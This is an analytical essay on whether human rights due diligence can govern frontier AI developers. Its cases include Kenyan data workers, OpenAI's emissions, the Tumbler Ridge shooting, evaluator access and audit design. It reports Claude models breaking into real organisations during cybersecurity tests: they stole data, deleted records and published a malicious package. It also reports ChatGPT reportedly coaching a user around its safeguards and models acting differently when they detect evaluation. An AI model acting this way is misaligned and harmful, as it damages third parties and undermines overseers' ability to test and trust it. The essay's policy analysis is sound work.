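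The complainants compare this five-year figure for OpenAI with the combined emissions of Norway and Ireland in a single year, which makes it look larger than it is. The average is about 23 million tonnes a year, less than 0.05% of the world's emissions. This is a lot for one company, but nobody could show that it caused a particular flood or failed harvest.

Due diligence does not necessarily require such proof, because a company can contribute to a harm alongside many others. OpenAI might reply that other companies own most of the data centres and power stations, so it is only directly linked to their emissions. But those companies build data centres partly to meet its orders, much as a factory runs a midnight shift to meet a brand's deadline. OpenAI has so far responded publicly that it works with partners who prioritise clean energy, but outsiders cannot check that without data on where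 the electricity comes from.

The Guiding Principles do not bind corporations, although the complainants describe them as among the legal standards that do (Nowak and van Veen, 2026, *Why OpenAI's Climate Impact is a Human Rights Issue*). The UN experts cannot order OpenAI to cut its emissions or publish anything, but they can send it a letter asking for an explanation.

ClientEarth hopes a favourable opinion will help in later lawsuits against AI companies. That is plausible, since courts sometimes use such opinions to interpret a company's duty of care. But even under a binding French law, the Paris court in the TotalEnergies case ordered only a fuller plan, not a cut in emissions.

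## Which risks from general-purpose AI can due diligence handle?

Human rights due diligence suits the harm to Kenyan data workers much better than the harm from OpenAI's greenhouse gas emissions. OpenAI could identify the workers, foresee the harm and use its contract with Sama to reduce it, and money and counselling would repair at least part of the damage. Nobody can identify the people its emissions will hurt. Most risks from general-purpose AI fall between these two.

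### From data workers to loss of control

The table sorts nine kinds of risk by whether the developer can identify the people at risk, foresee the harm, prevent it and repair it. The entries are rough judgments for a model that the developer runs on its own servers.

| Risk | People at risk | Foreseeable? | Developer's leverage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and data in the supply chain | Known workers and creators | Yes | Strong, through contracts | Pay, treatment, better conditions |
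| Privacy | Users, and people in the training data | Yes | Strong over its own data | Partial, since leaked data stays leaked |
| Discrimination | Known groups | Yes, for common uses | Strong over the model, weaker over customers | Possible, if people discover it |
| Harm to users | Known groups, such as distressed teenagers | Yes | Strong | Partial, and after a death only for relatives |
| Misuse by customers and states | Sometimes known groups | Often | Can refuse service | Rare |
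| Job loss | Whole occupations | In outline | Weak | Mostly through the state |
| Cyberattack | Almost any organisation and its users | Yes, in kind | Strong, through safeguards | Partial |
| Biological weapons | Potentially everyone | Yes, in kind | Strong, through safeguards | Beyond any company's means |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Disputed | Strong before release, perhaps none later | Perhaps none |

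Due diligence is well suited to risks involving data labour, privacy, discrimination and harm to users, because a developer can find the groups at risk and talk to them. But a company that tested and consulted only in English would miss safeguard failures in other languages. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), points to research in which GPT-4's safeguards were less reliable in languages that AI developers had neglected.

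Misuse by states is harder for due diligence to handle, even when the victims are obvious. OpenAI describes a user who asked ChatGPT to draft a proposal for a surveillance tool. The tool would have compared transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. OpenAI banned users who appeared to have links to Chinese government entities, but it could not tell whether anyone had built the tool. A banned user can turn to another model, and a Uyghur traveller under surveillance is unlikely to know that ChatGPT was involved, let alone complain.

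Job loss may affect more people than any of these risks, yet due diligence can do little about it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) tells companies to ask how a system could displace workers and so affect their rights to decent work and an adequate standard of living. But employers can usually replace staff with software lawfully, and the developer has little say in the decision. On a 2025 panel (dig.watch, *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management*), Richard Ringfield of BSR argued that many of AI's biggest effects would fall on society rather than on individuals. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) supports using human rights to guide AI, but accepts that the language of rights may not capture every important consideration, such as collective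 goods, and calls respect for rights necessary but not sufficient. A developer could warn governments early or help to pay for retraining, but only a state can change taxes and unemployment benefits.

With cyberattacks and biological weapons, the developer can foresee the kind of harm and already tests for it. It can refuse requests, vet customers or hold a model back. But it has no particular group of victims to consult beforehand, and it could not repair the damage from the worst outcomes.

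Loss of control has the same problems, though the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has warned about it too, according to CIVICUS Lens. Leverage applies awkwardly to this risk because a model is the developer's own product, not a business partner. A developer whose model escaped and did damage could hardly claim to be only directly linked to the harm.

### Tumbler Ridge: a warning OpenAI kept to itself

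On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. The attack injured about 25 others, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it. They had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before it told the police. The shooter also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation, which no court has tested,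 that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

Due diligence would have started before anyone reviewed the account. OpenAI was already scanning for violence, so it knew that some users might plan attacks. It could not consult their future victims, but it could have asked police, schools, threat assessment specialists and privacy advocates when it should report a user. It later brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and relaxed its criteria for reporting so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria.

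Severity is an argument for reporting early, because nobody can undo a killing. But reporting a private conversation to the police interferes with a right, and most people who write about violence are not planning any. Suppose that 30 of a chatbot's 300 million users are planning a murder, and that a filter catches 27 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 30,000 people. Human reviewers can clear most of them, but a lower threshold for calling the police will still lead to more innocent people being reported. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and Machado notes that it is hard to tell from this figure how many threats the company missed or how many people it wrongly reported. Machado wants the law to set the threshold, require human review and let people who are wrongly reported seek redress.

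The company's tracking was weaker than its initial detection. Its ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that the experts' work dated from several months earlier, so at least some of the new criteria probably existed before the shooting. A company that tracked its own measures would have reviewed recent bans to see which now warranted a referral.

The lawsuits mention another occasion, when OpenAI locked down its offices and told San Francisco police about a threat to its own staff. The circumstances differed, but due diligence is meant to stop a company from taking risks to itself more seriously than risks to others.

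Whether OpenAI owes the victims a remedy under the Guiding Principles depends on its part in the harm. If it only failed to pass on a warning, it may be only directly linked to the killings. If ChatGPT's answers helped the shooter prepare, OpenAI contributed to them. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). This is evidence that the safeguards often worked, but so many refusals should also have brought the second account to a reviewer's attention, unless nearly all of them came before the ban.

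By late September relatives, witnesses and the province had filed 38 lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in California. The province wants to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a new school. Its first claim rests on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient is dangerous may have to protect the intended victim. No court has applied this duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December it argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police, since it is not a therapist whose patient has threatened a "readily identifiable person". Due diligence does not require an identifiable victim, so the pupils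 of a school can count as people at risk even if nobody knows which school will be attacked.

OpenAI's conduct since the shooting also seems to fall short of the good-faith cooperation that the OECD expects in a dispute. British Columbia's premier accuses OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company also refused to give the province the shooter's chat logs, although it gave them to the federal police after a legal request.

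Due diligence might well have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, since the company has said that different criteria would have led to a referral to the police. It is much less certain that a referral would have saved anyone. The police would have had about eight months to act, but the person had not yet committed a violent crime and might not have named a target.

### Claude's break-ins during safety tests

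In July and August 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, built by an outside company called Irregular, a model had to attack a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains.

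Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, had happened in January.

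| Step | What due diligence would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Ask who could suffer if a test reached the internet, and check the supplier's set-up | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online |
| Act | Cut the connection and tell the model which systems were off limits | The instructions set no limit on where the model could look |
| Track | Monitor the tests as they ran | Anthropic reviewed old tests for internet access only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
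| Report | Tell the people affected and publish an account | Anthropic contacted the first three organisations three days after finding the incidents, reached two of them, and published three days later |
| Remedy | Repair the damage and compensate for losses | Anthropic worked with the organisations on repairs; no compensation is evident |

The first two steps could have prevented all four break-ins. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended, and a company that treated Irregular like any other supplier would have tested the connection for itself, just as a clothing brand would check that a factory's fire exit opens. But an ordinary security check would have found the same fault, and a human rights team might not have known to look for it.

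Due diligence might have added more after the break-ins. Anthropic contacted the organisations, but human rights belong to people, such as the users whose data the models took. In its July account, Anthropic does not mention any attempt to reach them. Whatever Irregular got wrong, Anthropic's own model did the damage in Anthropic's own test, so the company caused the harm or at least contributed to it. Under the Guiding Principles, it should therefore help to provide remedy.

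The misconfiguration does not explain everything the models did. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends). By September it had changed its view. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious.

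A separate British test shows why isolating the machines is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, a supplier check would have found no faulty connection. Asking who could get hurt might have led the institute to restrict the access, which it no longer gives as standard, but the question could not have revealed how the model would behave online.

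### Human choices and model behaviour

Public discussion of such incidents focuses on the models, and critics think this lets companies off too lightly. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that treating risk as a technical problem sidelines questions about rights, accountability and remedy. If the danger seems to lie inside the model, the developer and its technical experts get to define and manage it. Domino and Weedon cite the Hugging Face attack, where outside investigators treated governance as beyond their scope even though they described several human decisions that had contributed. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May, two months before the company disclosed the attack.

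The Claude incidents support much of their argument. People chose to switch off the safeguards, relied on a supplier's set-up and did not watch the logs. Anthropic has published far more about its models' reasoning than about any harm the break-ins caused. Prabhakaran and colleagues make a related criticism of AI research, citing a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology that found little discussion of why the bias was harmful, or to whom.

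But Anthropic's first account emphasised the human mistakes and understated the model's role. An inquiry that looked only at the misconfiguration would have missed how readily Mythos 5 dismissed the evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic needed technical experiments to find that out.

Some people therefore think that catastrophic risks need technical safety rules instead of human rights due diligence. Such a rule, like a threshold in a safety framework, can block a release before a victim comes forward. A developer could consult everyone it should about biological weapons and still not know whether its model can help make one, because only expert testing of the model can show that.

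However, technical rules depend on someone thinking of the right test. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution inside the permitted network, but its models ended up in roughly that situation. Passing a test also doesn't compensate people who are harmed. For catastrophic risks, technical rules should determine whether a model is safe enough to release. Due diligence is better suited to finding the people the tests don't cover, including data workers and the owners of neighboring computer systems.

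### Ranking harms when nobody knows the odds

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, try to combine the two approaches by measuring how much risk a model's answers pose to particular rights. An evaluator picks a setting, finds the tasks most likely to affect people's rights there, and designs ways to measure how bad a harmful answer would be, whom it would affect and how often the model gives one.

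Raman and colleagues use political journalism as their example. In a televised debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers had five models write news about the claim. A model could fail by repeating the claim without correcting it, by leaving out or playing down the incident, or by denying the claim without giving evidence. Someone else could easily check for at least the first two failures, so the method would give a regulator something closer to the repeat readings in Gujarat than to a social audit.

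The method has to be applied to a specific setting, though, and a general-purpose model is used in thousands. It covers the model's answers but not the supply chain. It also doesn't measure whether a harm can be repaired, because that depends on who is using the model. For example, a newspaper with careful editors can correct a false story before publication, but a website that publishes automatically cannot.

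Frequency is also impossible to measure for an event that has never happened. Suppose a model could help someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if the annual chance is one in a thousand, but only a thousandth of a death if the chance is one in a billion. Under the Guiding Principles, the epidemic would rank near the top in both cases, because severity comes first. Ranking by severity works well enough for a clothing brand, since anyone can see that a locked exit is dangerous and unlocking it costs nothing. An AI developer might have to give up billions in revenue to remove a danger that may not exist, and it cannot work out from a severity ranking how much to give up.

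Barrett and colleagues partly answer this question in their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework. The guidance takes companies through the Guiding Principles, from early assessment to complaints procedures. In a separate part on catastrophes, they advise companies to keep severe scenarios on a risk register even if the companies cannot yet measure their probability. They also advise companies to consider effects beyond the next year and decide in advance which events would make them reassess a scenario, such as a safeguard failing or much more powerful systems arriving early.

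This would keep the risk of an epidemic under consideration, and it could have helped Anthropic, which might have listed any sign of internet access during a test as such an event. It still sets no limit on how much remaining risk is acceptable for release. Barrett and colleagues reasonably wanted steps that an outsider could check even where nobody can measure the risk, but a company can pass such a check with a well-kept register and release the model anyway.

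Ranking by severity can also lead a developer to neglect smaller harms. If human extinction always comes first, the developer might never get to counselling for data workers. But the ranking matters only when a company cannot address every harm at once, and a company with billions in revenue can test its models for biological weapons risks and pay for counselling at the same time.

### Victims nobody can consult

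No company can consult the future victims of an epidemic or a loss of control over AI, because they could be anyone and some may not have been born. Public health officials, biosecurity researchers and people from countries with weak hospitals could speak for them, but many of the obvious candidates are technical specialists whom developers already consult for their safety frameworks.

This defeats much of the purpose of consultation. The women at Porgera knew who would take their compensation from them, and sewing staff know which door the manager locks, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a future epidemic. People can still say how much risk they are willing to accept for better medicines or cheaper services. That is a political question, and elected governments have a better claim to answer it than a panel the developer picks.

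Remedy fails for similar reasons. Compensating the families of a million victims at $1 million each would cost $1 trillion, about two and a half times Alphabet's revenue in 2025. The prospect of paying compensation gives a company too little reason to be careful if the disaster could bankrupt it. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no court to award compensation. Due diligence can therefore address these risks only through the steps that come before the harm.

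### When the weights are public

A developer that runs its own model can refuse a request, ban a user, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over downloaded copies. A licence may forbid misuse, and a hosting site can take the files down, but neither will stop someone who already has a copy and ignores the licence.

If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a model running on a home computer, no company would have detected the use, and the argument over when to call the police would not have arisen. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits partly because it was monitoring use. A developer that publishes its model's weights knows much less about what people do with them, so victims would find it harder to show that the developer could have foreseen a particular attack. This is odd because the model could be more dangerous when nobody monitors its use.

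The Guiding Principles can partly correct this. The developer chooses to publish the weights, so it cannot use its lack of leverage afterwards as an excuse. Before publishing, it should assess the harm assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards. It could also first offer the model through its own servers for some months to see how people misuse it. That would not reveal everything, because people who intend serious harm may wait until they can download the model.

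Publication also has benefits for human rights. A hospital can use a published model without sending patients' records to a foreign company, outside researchers can check it for bias, and a government cannot easily cut its critics off from it. These benefits may well outweigh the harm from misuse if the model mainly writes and translates. But if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer has good reason to keep the weights private even when the probability of harm is uncertain, because neither the harm nor the release could be reversed.

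## What would make a due diligence duty bind a frontier developer?

Under the Guiding Principles, nobody can make a developer assess a model before publishing its weights, or stop it from publishing them if the assessment finds problems. A due diligence duty would bind a developer only if someone outside the company could check the assessment and then make the company delay release, change the model or pay.

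### The White House accord

The United States government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company is to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and assign a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

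The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 included no way of monitoring whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well 16 companies had kept the promises, based on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies had probably done more than they published, since most of the promises did not require them to publish anything.

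The new accord adds an outside check, but the companies hire the auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and could gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair given the record of social auditors.

### Finishing the assessment before release

Developers already let outsiders test some models before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and in September 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. But the developer sets the release date, so testers who run out of time can do little except report that they did not finish.

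A binding rule would bar a developer from releasing a model until the assessment was complete. The developer would submit the version it meant to sell, because an earlier one may behave differently. It would have to answer each finding in writing, and a named executive would sign the result before any customer could use the model. The assessment would cover effects on people as well as dangerous capabilities. For example, it would check whether the safeguards work in Swahili and whether the people who labelled the training data had access to counselling. Any later change large enough to affect the results would reopen the assessment.

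Even this would be too late for some harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing developers, proposes that auditors examine models that companies use only internally. The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that applied only to releases would have missed it. The duty should therefore also require a check before a developer runs a dangerous internal test, such as one with the safety filters switched off.

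### Choosing, paying and rechecking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing, under a public body that could withdraw their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They are less definite about who should pay the auditors, and call only for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

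The Gujarat experiment suggests going further and having a regulator assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $40 million a year from OpenAI alone, more than three times the annual budget of the Bangladesh Accord. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can do this work and many have ties to the developers. One of OpenAI's current assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an auditor that might later sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

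Surprise rechecks would be easier to do on AI models than in factories. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives a dangerous answer to no more than one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. An inspector could test this through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. A hundred safe answers would prove very little. The inspector would need about 3,000 in a row to be 95% confident that the claim was true, but a program can send that many requests in an afternoon.

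Unlike a factory building, a model can sometimes detect that it is being inspected. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI which found that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Even if a recheck came without warning to the company, the model could therefore still detect it and behave differently. Inspectors would also need records of real use, with users' identities removed.

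### What evaluators can see now

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice of that time, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. The second, for the most advanced companies, would give auditors more confidential material and let them rely less on what the company tells them. The fourth would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the developer, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

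Even limited access can produce unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey that was too small and loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the review, but METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the findings.

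In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The access OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one evaluator's terms. The table also draws on Apollo Research and Mowshowitz.

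| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, within agreed access |
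| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any extra access; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce accepts no payment, can read the models' raw reasoning, and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. These are much better terms than a social auditor gets. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has disclosed that it must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee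 OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but a legal deadline for publication would stop a developer from using the delay to hide an embarrassing finding.

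None of the four pilots covers harm to data workers or job applicants. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader scope that includes misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm, but they do not list working conditions among the main risks. A developer could pass such an audit even if its suppliers paid staff $2 an hour to read descriptions of torture.

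### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on a developer's employees to tell them what to ask for. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him around the start of October 2026, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

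The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model and said they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access.

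Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more of them. It could still have given its reasons to the three people in writing. They had feared that OpenAI might end outside evaluation, but its later agreement with METR shows that it did not.

The dispute matters for auditing even if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so they have reason to say little. The evaluator may then never learn what information is missing. Before the dismissals, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had asked OpenAI why it gave METR and another evaluator, Redwood, data from only a limited period of the Hugging Face incident, and whether it had refused them anything.

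A statute could let any worker, including the contractors whom California's law leaves out, speak privately to an accredited auditor or the regulator without asking permission. The auditor would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and workers who sold secrets or gave them to a rival would get no protection. If a company dismissed someone soon after such a conversation, it would have to prove to a court that it had another reason. In a June 2024 letter quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of broad confidentiality agreements and asked for more freedom to speak.

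### Stopping a release and paying victims

An auditor's warning changes little if the developer can release the model anyway. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model, but a regulator that learns of a danger only at launch will act too late. A waiting period before release would help. In the United States, a company may start testing a new medicine on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. A developer could likewise file its finished assessment and release the model 30 days later, unless the regulator objected.

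This power needs limits, because a government could use it against a company it disliked. The regulator should have to give written reasons based on a finding in the assessment, and a court should be able to hear an appeal within days. The regulator also needs protection from ministerial instructions like the one BAFA received in Germany.

Victims need to be able to sue whether or not the regulator acts. As in France, the law could make a developer pay for harm that proper due diligence would have prevented. It could go further and make the developer prove that a step it skipped would not have prevented the harm. Suppose a chatbot encouraged a teenager's thoughts of suicide, and the developer had never tested long conversations with distressed users. Under that rule, the family would have to prove the harm and the failure to test, and the developer would have to show that the test would not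 have revealed the danger.

Developers might respond to a due diligence duty by keeping fewer records, so a missing record should count against them. A favourable audit should not be a complete defence, because developers would then buy audits for protection. There must also be money to compensate victims. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI, and suggest that governments buying AI require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers it.

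### Objections to a binding duty

Regulators may not understand the models well enough to judge them. Brundage and colleagues agree that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and give this as one reason for using private auditors. But their own example of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving certification too much to the manufacturer. A regulator needs only enough specialists to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests and recognise a bad test. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, so such specialists exist.

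A yearly review would be out of date within weeks. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports in May and October, two to three months later. Brundage and colleagues would let audit findings lapse automatically when the underlying facts changed, require a new review after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing systems continuously. This would keep reviews current in principle, but it takes a lot of labour. If a developer released a dozen models a year and each needed a two-month review, the reviews would keep two teams of auditors busy all year. A yearly review would still be enough for matters that change slowly, such as how a supplier treats its staff.

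The objection that one country cannot bind developers competing worldwide is harder to answer. A government can set conditions for selling in its market, and few developers would want to give up sales in Europe or the United States. It has much less control over a model that a foreign company uses internally or publishes for download. A strict rule on releases could therefore delay careful developers while others carried on. But the objection applies mainly to requirements that cause delay. A developer can pay for data workers' counselling or compensate someone its model has harmed whatever its rivals do, and neither would take much time.

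Compliance costs could also protect the largest companies from competition. A $10 million audit would take 0.025% of OpenAI's annual revenue but 2.5% of Mistral's. A levy based on revenue would remove most of this difference. The depth of the audit could also depend on what a model can do, so that a small company would face a lighter check for an ordinary model but a full audit for a very dangerous one. Without audits, though, careful developers are at a disadvantage, because a careless rival can make the same safety claims for less money.

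### Licensing, strict liability and technical standards

Due diligence is one of several ways to regulate developers. Licensing requires a company to get official approval before it releases a model. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Technical standards set specific requirements, such as how to isolate a computer during a hacking test. The table compares how well each approach would deal with five kinds of harm.

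| Harm | Due diligence | Licensing | Strict liability | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma among data workers | Good | None | Weak | None |
| A state uses a working model for repression | Some, through leverage | Only if the licence restricts customers | Weak | None |
| A break-in from a badly isolated test | Some | Only if it covers internal tests | Pays afterwards | Good |
| An injury that nobody foresaw | Weak | Weak | Good | None |
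| Help with making a biological weapon | Weak | Good | Too late | Good, if a reliable test exists |

Licensing is best for irreparable harm, because the developer has to show that its model is safe before releasing it. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States began requiring approval for new medicines only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. But a licensing authority examines the product, so it would have no reason to ask who labelled the data. Without a reliable test, it would also either approve dangerous models or block useful ones.

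A precise standard requiring someone to check the internet connection before each test would have been the surest way to prevent the Claude break-ins that began with a faulty connection. An inspector could have confirmed that the checks were done. Precise standards work less well for decisions that need judgment, such as when OpenAI should have called the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

Strict liability covers harm that neither a regulator nor the developer had thought of. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes close to strict liability for software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The developer is normally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. The directive covers death,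 physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim, so the job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to rely on another law.

Due diligence can catch harm from a model that works as its developer intended. A model that helps a police force track an ethnic minority may pass every safety test, a court might find no defect in it, and a licensing authority might have approved it for translation and data analysis. Of the four approaches, only due diligence would require the developer to ask who the customer was, what it planned to do and who might suffer, and then to use its leverage over the customer to prevent or reduce the harm. It is also the only one that would require the developer to examine how its suppliers treat data workers.
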